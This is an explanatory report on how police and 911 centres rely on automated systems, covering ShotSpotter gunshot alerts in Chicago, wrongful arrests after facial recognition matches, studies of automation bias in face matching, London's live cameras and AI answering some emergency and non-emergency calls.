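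The company says that reviewers train for two months and must identify gunfire with 99% accuracy. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, told the Associated Press that he did not know whether the software and reviewer together did better than the software alone, and that the company should test this. Local dispatchers and police judged the sounds themselves until 2011, when the company's reviewers took over. Those reviewers may never learn what officers found at the scene.

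According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the alert then appeared in an app used by the city's emergency call centre, analysts in the police districts and officers with police phones. An analyst reported the alert to the call centre, which sent a car with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Officers could also respond directly from the app. As with a camera alert, the dispatcher had no caller to question.

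### What officers found when they arrived

The Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021, an average of 97 a day. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. Of those outcomes, 4,556 indicated evidence of a gun crime, or 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all alerts.

These percentages probably understate how often there was evidence of a shooting, because the study counted every alert separately, including several thousand that the call centre had marked as duplicates. If three alerts concern one shooting and officers file one crime report, two of the alerts may seem to have produced nothing.

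They are also a poor measure of false alerts. Officers may find no evidence after a correct alert because everyone has left, the shooter has picked up the shell casings, or the gun was a revolver, which doesn't eject them. EFF (2021), a digital rights group, quotes Deborah Witzburg, then deputy inspector general for public safety, as saying that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value".

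How thoroughly police search after an alert can affect what they find. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, reports that officers in some departments get out of their cars and search thoroughly, occasionally with dogs trained to find casings, while officers in other departments, often short-staffed ones, take a quick look for victims and suspects. Officers who expect to find nothing may search less carefully and therefore find less, which would confirm their low opinion of the alerts.

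Of 940 alerts in New York in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. The share of alerts that were real shootings could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

### How the company arrives at 97%

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire, with a recording, a time and a place. The company claims 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The false-positive rate is a share of alerts, so the company is in effect claiming that 99.5% of alerts are correct.

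Both figures depend on police departments reporting mistakes. According to SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), its contracts guarantee at least 90% accuracy, and customers pay less if the system falls short. The formula is

accuracy = 1 − (false alerts + missed shootings) / (alerts + missed shootings).

Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts and reports 5 false ones and 19 missed shootings. The official accuracy is 97.6%. Now suppose fireworks caused another 300 of the alerts, an invented number, and officers found an empty street each time but reported no error. The official figure would still be 97.6%, but the true one would be about 68%. The formula misses these errors because it counts an alert as correct unless someone reports otherwise.

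Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed the company's calculation. It also tested whether customers who rarely report errors were inflating the result. Removing them, or assuming that they reported more errors, lowered the calculated accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the test compared these customers with others, who may not know which of their alerts were false either. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) likewise argue that this way of calculating accuracy lacks scientific rigour.

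Test shots provide firmer evidence, but only about how often the systems detect real gunfire. VerBruggen cites studies in which gunshot detection systems identified 70% of test shots in St. Louis and over 99% in Charleston. To measure false alerts, testers would also need to set off fireworks near the microphones, without telling the reviewers, and count how many led to alerts.

SoundThinking also argues that police would soon lose confidence in the system and stop relying on it if it kept sending them on dead-end calls. The Copenhagen trial suggests that people do discount alerts that are usually wrong. But Chicago's officers had orders to respond, so the number of responses is weak evidence of how much they trusted the alerts.

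### An area's alerts as a reason to stop someone

The Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to at least one investigatory stop, in which police briefly detain someone they suspect of a crime. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts and recovered guns during the stops in 152 of the cases. The true number of stops is probably higher because record-keeping was poor.

A search of officers' written accounts turned up another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by event number. The Inspector General read 72 of them. In ten, the officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it. One of the ten stops led to an arrest.

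In one case, a man crossing the street made an obscene gesture at passing officers, who noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket. They wrote that they reasonably believed it could be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby. They stopped him, patted him down and found no weapon.

Better decisions about individual alerts would not prevent this form of overreliance. Under US law, being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but officers can take the area into account. Officers found no evidence of a gun crime after most alerts, yet an area's alert history may look like objective evidence about it. Alert histories also exist only where the city has installed sensors, so they can make two equally violent neighbourhoods look very different.

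The sample is too small to show how common the practice was. An article listed by the National Institute of Justice, on research in Chicago and Kansas City, reports no increase in police enforcement when officers responded to alerts rather than 911 calls. That is reassuring about how officers respond to alerts, but it may not apply to stops they justify by citing earlier alerts.

### Callers who wait behind the sensors

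Most of the cases so far have concerned whether someone responds to an alert. In Chicago, police did respond, and this also affected callers who needed the same officers. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, doctoral candidates in economics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how response times for the most urgent 911 calls, known as Priority 1, changed as the city introduced sensors in some districts but not others.

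According to VerBruggen, dispatch took 22% longer in districts with sensors, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, puts the delays at one minute for dispatch and nearly two for arrival. These delays affected people who had called 911, although Vogel describes them as delays in responding to the alerts.

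VerBruggen doubts that the burden was large. The study counted about 70 dispatches to alerts a day, which took 75 hours of officers' time. That is roughly 12 minutes a month for each of the nearly 12,000 officers. Districts with sensors received about six alerts a day, while the average district had 73 Priority 1 dispatches.

But an average over the whole force hides what happens when most patrol cars are already busy. Suppose a district has ten cars, each incident occupies one car for an average of an hour, and incidents arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives these average waits for a free car:

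| Share of time that cars are busy | Average wait | Average wait with 5% more incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |

The example doesn't use Chicago's numbers, and a real dispatcher would move urgent calls up the queue. That would not have helped Priority 1 callers much, because the alerts had top priority too. But the example shows why a little extra work can cause a long delay on a busy night, and it fits the study's finding that delays were greatest when few officers were available or alerts were most frequent.

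SoundThinking generally responds to criticism that alerts slow 911 responses by saying that the sensors detect gunfire nobody had reported and that less urgent calls should wait. This reasonably justifies delaying calls such as noise complaints, but the study measured delays to the most urgent calls.

A comparison like this can mislead if something else changed in the same districts at the same time, and Chicago began opening its district analysis centres in 2017, the year ShotSpotter's large expansion started. The result may also depend on how many officers a city has and how it ranks the alerts. University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reports that researchers found no meaningful effect on police response times in Detroit. In Durham, North Carolina, which gave alerts second-highest priority, the alerts increased calls at that level by only about 2% citywide.

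Even so, the Chicago study is the most direct evidence that alerts can draw responders away from callers when the number of responders is fixed. Someone across town who calls about a break-in may wait longer for the police, and will never know that an alert caused the delay.

### Faster to shootings, with few extra victims found

Alerts seem to bring police to gunfire sooner. In Chicago in 2024, officers took about 12 minutes to arrive when there was an alert but no 911 call, and about 14.5 minutes when there was a call but no alert. These were different incidents, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. A study of Milwaukee, Denver and Richmond, California, found that alerts saved nearly a minute, mostly because departments assigned an officer sooner. Alerts also give a more precise location than many callers can, and research in Chicago and Kansas City found that officers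 stopped their cars closer to the scene after alerts.

It is less clear whether sending police to sensor alerts reduces shootings or helps solve them. A study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found a 24% fall in assaults and homicides. In Chicago and Kansas City, Eric Piza and colleagues found no measurable reduction in gun crime and no increase in solved cases. VerBruggen points out that many of these studies are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, and that preventing even one homicide a year might justify Chicago's annual spending of roughly $9 million.

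VerBruggen's figures from Chicago police data for January to September 2024 show how much a caller adds to an alert. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Alert and 911 call | Alert only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 8,000 | about 25,000 |
| Cases in which officers gave aid to a gunshot victim | 152 | 8 |
| Guns recovered | about 400 | about 100 |
| Arrests | about 400 | about 100 |
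| Alerts per case of aid | about 54 | about 3,100 |
| Alerts per gun recovered | about 20 | about 250 |

The eight cases without a call are the clearest benefit, because those victims might otherwise have waited much longer for help or died. Alerts may also have brought help sooner in some of the 152. SoundThinking says that in 2020 and early 2021, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers reported. A change in gun violence is unlikely to explain the difference between eight in nearly nine months and over 800 in 17 months, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of a victim found by ShotSpotter.

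A dispatcher could use this pattern to rank alerts. Columbus, Ohio, treats an alert as second priority and raises it to first if a caller says someone has been shot. But police lose some of their head start while they wait for the call.

The rule also depends on people continuing to call. A 2020 study of St. Louis by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, which the Inspector General cites, found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by around 30% after the city installed the sensors, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. VerBruggen suggests that residents may leave it to ShotSpotter to report gunfire. If so, people who never see an alert are, in a sense, relying on the system too much. Someone who hears shots and assumes the police already know does not tell them that a boy is wounded, which the microphones can't detect.

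### After the shutdown

Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised during his campaign to end the contract, and the system stopped operating on 22 September 2024. Shortly afterwards, some aldermen and business leaders offered to help pay for it, but the city did not bring it back.

Since then, the news site CWB Chicago has counted cases in which someone was found shot in a formerly covered area and ShotSpotter might have helped, because nobody had called about the shots or callers gave a wrong or vague location. It had counted 55 cases by VerBruggen's October 2025 review. The tally can't show how many of these people an alert would have helped, and there is no matching count of callers whom police reached sooner because officers were no longer answering alerts.

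Researchers could use the shutdown to check Topper and Ferrazares's result. If alerts caused the delays, response times to Priority 1 calls should have improved after September 2024 in the districts that lost the sensors, compared with those that never had them. No study making this comparison appears to have been published.

### Sending a drone first

Some police departments can now also send drones to ShotSpotter alerts. In New York, according to Fernández's *Called 911?*, police remotely deploy drones that fly themselves from station houses to selected priority calls, including these alerts, and stream video to officers' phones. St. Louis has adopted a programme in which police pilots fly two drones from a station roof to emergencies, including ShotSpotter alerts.

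Flock, which makes gunshot detectors and drones, sells a system that can send a drone in response to a gunshot alert, a 911 call or a number-plate match, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*. In Dunwoody, Georgia, which uses Flock's detectors and drone software, one of 12 licensed employees operates the drone, according to Police1's *How Dunwoody Police use drones to speed response and improve officer safety*, part of a series that Flock sponsored. Berkeley, California, and Bridgeport, Connecticut, turned down proposals for Flock drones.

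In St. Louis and Dunwoody, a person flies the drone, while in New York police deploy it and it flies itself. None of these cities appears to let an alert launch a drone without a human decision, although the software could probably be set up to allow it.

Drones could reduce the competition between alerts and callers for officers' time. Mitch McCoy, the St. Louis police department's director of public affairs, said a drone might answer some calls instead of an officer. In a two-month pilot in Fort Worth, Texas, drones went to 162 emergency calls, and police closed 11 of them without sending anyone. Unlike gunshot sensors, the people who made those calls could presumably say what was wrong and call back if police had missed something.

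When an alert comes in, the drone's video may be the only other information the operator has. If the Chicago figures are a guide, the video will usually show nothing of interest, and the operator will have to decide whether that is enough reason not to send officers. The video could miss a person who has been shot and is under a tree, between two cars or behind a front door.

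## Facial recognition matches and the officers who act on them

A facial recognition match directs police to a particular person, rather than just to a location as a gunshot alert does, and that person may then have to prove that the software is wrong.

Police use facial recognition software in two ways. Detectives search a database of known faces for a match to a photograph of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a shop's camera. In live use, cameras scan a crowd, and the software compares every passer-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, cites British government figures showing that police ran more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, and that live scanning contributed to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) in the year to September 2025.

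An officer responding to a live alert has the person in front of them and can ask for a name and look at a passport, but a person identified through a database search may be hundreds of miles away and unaware that anyone suspects them. The detective then has to look for evidence elsewhere. In many of the known wrongful arrests, nobody looked for that evidence.

### Why a large database usually contains a lookalike

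The software represents each face as a vector, a long list of numbers. It usually scores the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). A database search returns a ranked list of the highest-scoring faces. The list can include dozens or even hundreds of candidates, and many systems show a score and details such as a criminal record next to each face (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). An examiner then decides which candidate, if any, is the suspect.

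A score of 85 out of 100 measures how alike two faces are on the software's own scale, not the chance that the software has found the right person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the suspect's face was among them. If it wasn't, the software still returns a ranked list of candidates, but all of them are wrong.

Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in a million for the suspect. In a database of *n* strangers, the chance of at least one false match is

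1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*.

If a facial recognition system had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring the wrong person above its match threshold, the chance of at least one false match would be about 10% in a database of 100,000 people, 63% in a database of a million and over 99% in a database of five million. In the largest database, a detective should expect about five lookalikes above the threshold, so even if the suspect is there too, he is only one of about six candidates. This error rate is hypothetical, and a blurred image would raise it.

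### Robert Williams and the line-up

After someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit in 2018, facial recognition software matched a grainy image from the shop's video to Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* says police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the US to follow a false facial recognition match. WXYZ, a Detroit television station, reported that the prosecutor later dismissed the case.

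Before the arrest, police put Williams's photograph in a line-up instead of establishing where he had been at the time of the theft. A security contractor picked him out. She had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft, so she was making the same comparison as the software, from the same footage.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. It also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition and had not trained its officers in the risks.

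A real eyewitness would not have solved the problem. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the ACLU's explanation from a later case. When the software returns an innocent person, that person looks like the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like the innocent person, not like the culprit. He is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does, and the witness will tend to choose him.

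In an illustrative case, the evidence so far makes it 50% likely that a suspect is the thief, and a witness would pick the real thief from a line-up 80% of the time. She might pick an innocent man 10% of the time if detectives suspected him for a reason unrelated to his appearance, but 60% of the time if software chose him for his resemblance to the thief. Her choice would raise the probability of guilt to 89% for the first suspect, but only to 57% for the second. A detective who treats the two line-ups as equally good evidence will be badly overconfident about the second man.

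Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, agreeing to new rules without admitting liability. The city paid him $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detectives can now request a search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify.

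Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead. In their report, they must describe any weaknesses in the image and state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If the database has six photographs of a man and the search found only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or the light in that photograph.

To make an arrest, detectives now need independent, reliable evidence in addition to a facial recognition match and a line-up. They also need an independent reason before they can hold a line-up. The witness must have seen the crime, the officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and the witness must look at the photographs one at a time. The department also agreed to audit earlier arrests that followed a facial recognition lead and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the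 agreement until June 2028.

These rules seem well aimed. According to the ACLU of Michigan, every wrongful arrest in Detroit involving facial recognition stemmed from a line-up based on a match. The rules also restrict what detectives can do once they believe a match, so they don't require detectives to get better at judging one. Baltimore County's response to the gun alert at Kenwood relied more on retraining.

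### Arrests with no other evidence

Most police departments have no court supervising them. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reported that police often failed to check alibis and ignored contradictory evidence.

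The Post had detailed records from 23 departments, according to the article as quoted on Slashdot. Fifteen of them had made at least one arrest after a facial recognition match without other evidence. That is a lot of departments, but the count doesn't measure what share of arrests lacked other evidence. The 23 were not a random sample, because reporters could examine only departments whose records they could obtain.

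The article counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the US. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 since 2019, according to Reason. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reports that police rarely tell defendants they used facial recognition, so the true number is probably higher.

Several of the cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026 involve people with unusually strong alibis. Jalil Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles from the car park in Jacksonville, Florida, where someone sold a stolen car in April 2025. His time cards showed he was at work. The software rated him an "85 percent match", a witness and the witness's brother then viewed a photo line-up, and he spent 86 days in jail. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state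 she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

An innocent person who lived two streets from the crime and spent the evening alone would find it much harder to get the charges dropped. The known cases may therefore be mostly those where the mistake was easiest to prove.

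A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. In Jacksonville, an online impostor sent photographs of a supermarket manager to an undercover officer who was pretending to be a 13-year-old girl. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that facial recognition correctly identified the man in the pictures. Officers arrested him without finding out who had sent the pictures. The case cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

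WUSF says that officers routinely did this kind of investigative work before AI. This is weak evidence of deskilling, because a detective who doesn't trace the sender of a message may know how to do it but see no need once the software has supplied a name.

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. His office said it was wrong to assume the match was the deciding factor in Richardson's case. Reason magazine could identify only one other investigative step, the line-up.

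A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view of matches in November 2026, when he refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable or what counts as corroboration. A line-up built on a match can look like independent evidence, so a ban on arrests from a match alone might not have helped Richardson, though Detroit's rule would have.

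### How a suggested answer shifts a comparison of faces

Examiners are supposed to catch the software's mistakes by comparing the faces themselves. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a suggested answer affects such comparisons. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Some saw no suggestion. Others saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and believed it came from a computer or another human. For each labelled pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information.

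| Label | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A "same person" label therefore led to about eight more false matches in every 100 pairs of different people than a "different people" label. Volunteers remained about as good at telling the faces apart, but the label changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. In borderline cases, it could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". This automation bias was modest, and labels supposedly written by a human had almost exactly the same effect. If Detroit's second examiner knows what the first one decided, the second signature may add less protection than it seems to.

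*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested a more helpful aid. The 129 participants first answered alone, then saw an answer from a simulated system that was correct 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the system. When the system was wrong, the share of correct answers fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long participants had seen the faces. They had little chance to catch the error because the faces had already disappeared from the screen.

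In total, the system's advice led participants to correct 1,513 wrong answers and abandon 138 right ones. Following the advice helps overall when the system is right on more than nine pairs in ten, but it can only do harm in a database search for someone who isn't in the database, because every suggested match is then wrong.

Showing a similarity score might help people judge when to disagree with a facial recognition system. Mueller and colleagues tested this with a real system that made no errors on their 160 pairs of faces, of which only 10% showed different people. One group saw the system's score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group without scores became more inclined to say "match" and so missed more of the rare mismatches. Nobody in either group got every pair right, although they could have done so by always agreeing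 with the system.

A score can also mislead people. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a suspect and three presumably innocent candidates with randomly assigned scores. Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as looking more like the suspect than the one with 84 (4.2 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale). But they were no more likely to identify him as the culprit. In a second task, the researchers described one candidate, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes before. Of the participants who chose someone, 51% chose that candidate, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two.

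The faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, and most participants were white, so the contrast between scores and criminal records may partly reflect race. Regardless of this contrast, 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second accused one of three innocent people.

None of these participants were police examiners, but professional examiners have made errors in about 30% of cases on simulated searches, according to research that Stewart and Kukucka cite, and only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. They recommend hiding scores and criminal records until the examiner has recorded a decision, and asking a second examiner to decide without knowing the first one's answer. They also suggest adding some faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who died before it. An examiner who picked one would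 learn that it was a mistake, which is feedback that examiners, operators and dispatchers rarely get.

### London's live cameras

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition in London for an independent report published in 2019. They assessed 42 alerts, and officers reviewing the images judged 26 of them credible. Other officers stopped 22 of those people and lost the other four in the crowd. The system had misidentified 14 of the 22 people stopped. Live facial recognition in London has changed a great deal since these trials.

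The officers' review helped. Of the people they stopped, 36% were correct matches, compared with at most 29% of all 42 alerts, even if the four people who got away are counted as correct. But the officers still accepted more wrong matches than correct ones. Fussey and Murray described a presumption to intervene, in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone instead of a suggestion to assess.

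The Met's current figures are much better. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports the Met's claim that its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 faces. In *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that campaigns against the technology, puts the year's total at 4.2 million faces, which would make the false alert rate even lower.

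An error rate per face scanned makes alerts look more reliable than they are, because almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and reported an error rate of 0.0009%. But eight of their 209 alerts were wrong, so an officer who acted on an alert had about a 4% chance of approaching the wrong person.

The Met still does well by this stricter measure. If each of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 followed a correct alert, and false alerts were about as common then as in the 2025 count, no more than about 1.2% of alerts were false. The police are therefore right that errors in live use have become rare, and an officer who trusts an alert is usually justified. In the worked example at the beginning, by contrast, 92% of alerts were false.

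The figures leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. Arrest counts also miss some of the harm to people stopped by mistake. In 2024, officers detained Shaun Thompson and threatened him with arrest after a false match. He showed them bank cards and a passport, but says these didn't convince them.

High accuracy may make such mistakes harder to correct. Suppose 99% of alerts are right, and one wanted person in 100 carries convincing false documents. Among 10,000 people stopped after an alert, 99 will be wanted people with false documents and 100 will be innocent people with real ones. An officer who sees a convincing passport in a name other than the wanted person's should therefore go from 99% confidence in the alert to about 50%. After dozens of correct alerts, the officer may give the passport too little weight.

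In 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger produced several forms of identification in his own name, but Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's vehicle licensing department. The officer called his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check his fingerprints. In a 2026 deposition, the officer accepted that the arrest should never have happened.

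London's cameras are likely to scan more people. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met plans to use such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. At the 2025 error rate, scanning five times as many faces would produce about 60 false alerts a year.

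Britain still has no law specifically on police use of live facial recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully because the force's policy left officers too much discretion. In April 2026, the High Court rejected a similar challenge to the Met by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the judges found the Met's policy adequately limits where and how officers can use the technology. They said the claimants had only "faintly asserted" that the policy was discriminatory, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

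Thompson plans to appeal. The Met had separately paid him a settlement, and in September 2024 it narrowed the categories of people it could put on a watchlist. The government has promised to put a legal framework before Parliament, but it also plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. Clarke reports in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, warned that "clumsy" regulation could strangle the technology at birth.

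The Met's low error rate also applies only to live scanning. Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, plans to sue Thames Valley Police after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a burglar. British police run about 300,000 searches a year on the national database, and apparently no one has published a count of how often these searches have led officers to the wrong person.

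## Emergency call centres that hand calls to AI, and the question of deskilling

In the cases described so far, software raised an alert and a person decided what to do. Some American 911 centres now let software handle certain calls from start to finish. Call-takers hear from these callers only if the software transfers them, which raises the question of how well call-takers will maintain their skills for the calls they still handle.

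Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which the trade sites FireRescue1 and EMS1 reported in December 2026. It counts centres that are still considering a purchase together with those where AI answers thousands of calls. The respondents were individuals, so a large centre could be counted several times, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Unless the respondents came from a random sample of centres, the 42% is only a rough sign of interest. They thought AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace people.

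### What the centres hand over

With most of these tools, a person still handles the call. In Norfolk, Virginia, software transcribes 911 calls as they happen, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). A call-taker who missed a house number can look for it in the text instead of asking again. Carbyne, which sells software to 911 centres, offers a feature that displays a foreign-language caller's words in English and translates the call-taker's replies. The call-taker can still hear the caller's tone but can't spot a mistranslation without knowing the language. Snohomish County in Washington State is piloting an assistant, Cora, that logs notes and addresses and displays guidance for the type of emergency, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, calls AI in these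 centres a decision-support tool in *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025).

On non-emergency lines, the software answers calls itself. People call these lines about noise, police reports or overgrown grass, and the staff who answer them often answer 911 too. The software talks to callers in a synthetic voice and transfers those who ask for a person or seem to have an emergency. Snohomish County's version has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. Norfolk's relieved staff of about a third of non-emergency calls soon after its launch in September 2026, and WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* puts the later figure at over 40%. The US telecommunications agency NTIA reports reductions of up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and 36% on average in Monterey County, California.

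These figures measure the work that staff no longer do, and they include callers who got a wrong answer. Steven Summerlin, who manages Norfolk's centre, hopes emergency response will become faster, but he has given no data showing that it has.

In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system cut dispatchers' non-emergency calls by 56% over 30 days. Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, reports that in its early days the system also told some people to file online reports for car crashes to which the county would have sent an officer. The system passes a call to a dispatcher when it detects trigger words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". A caller can describe an emergency without using any of these three words, for example by saying that his wife has gone grey and won't answer him.

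Karl Fasold, who runs the 911 centre in New Orleans, told Axios (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026) that an AI mistake on a non-emergency line is an inconvenience, whereas on 911 someone could die. He is right about most calls, but some callers misjudge how serious their problem is and ring the non-emergency line with an emergency. If AI answers that line, the software has the first chance to detect the emergency.

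### Repeat crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans also uses software to answer some 911 calls. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the centre, has used Carbyne's tool for one kind of call since autumn 2023. Fasold says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings 20 or more calls. Someone ringing about a heart attack has to wait behind them.

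OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the procedure, partly to correct a newspaper story that AI was replacing the city's call-takers. The AI answers only when responders already know about a crash, every call-taker is busy, and a new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It tells the caller they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the AI says that 911 knows about the accident. It then asks the caller to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says they may hang up otherwise.

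The AI can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, according to Fox News. If someone hangs up while waiting for a call-taker, staff can ring back.

The question protects a caller who has a different emergency. It does less for one who says yes by mistake, perhaps because she has seen a second crash around the corner. The nineteenth caller may also be the only one who noticed a child lying behind the barrier, which a call-taker could have learned by asking what she saw, but she may hang up because she assumes the other eighteen mentioned it.

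Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprinted newspaper article, gives a broader rule than OPCD's: anyone calling from near a crash goes straight to the AI. OPCD should know its own system better. But according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, OPCD says the AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash. Under OPCD's rule, every call-taker would have to be busy during at least three-quarters of those calls. That is possible at rush hour in a short-staffed centre, particularly as crash calls keep people busy.

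The tool had a much harder test on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a pickup truck into crowds on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Fasold told the newspaper that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and then routed them to a person, and that the incident was classified as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. The article doesn't attribute that classification to the AI, and a human call-taker might well have made the same one after hearing that a truck had hit someone and driven on. It is less clear why the AI answered at all, since under OPCD's rule responders should already have known about a crash nearby. Either there was an earlier report that Fasold was not counting, or the rule was broader then.

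Estimates of the time saved also differ. Fasold told the newspaper that the centre gets back at least two hours of call-taker time a day, but IBTimes UK reports his estimate as roughly an hour for each dispatcher. The two-hour figure fits the volume of events better. Carbyne says the tool triaged more than 3,500 events in 90 days, or about 39 a day. If each event was one call, two hours a day would mean a plausible saving of three minutes per call, while an hour for each of ten dispatchers would mean about 15 minutes.

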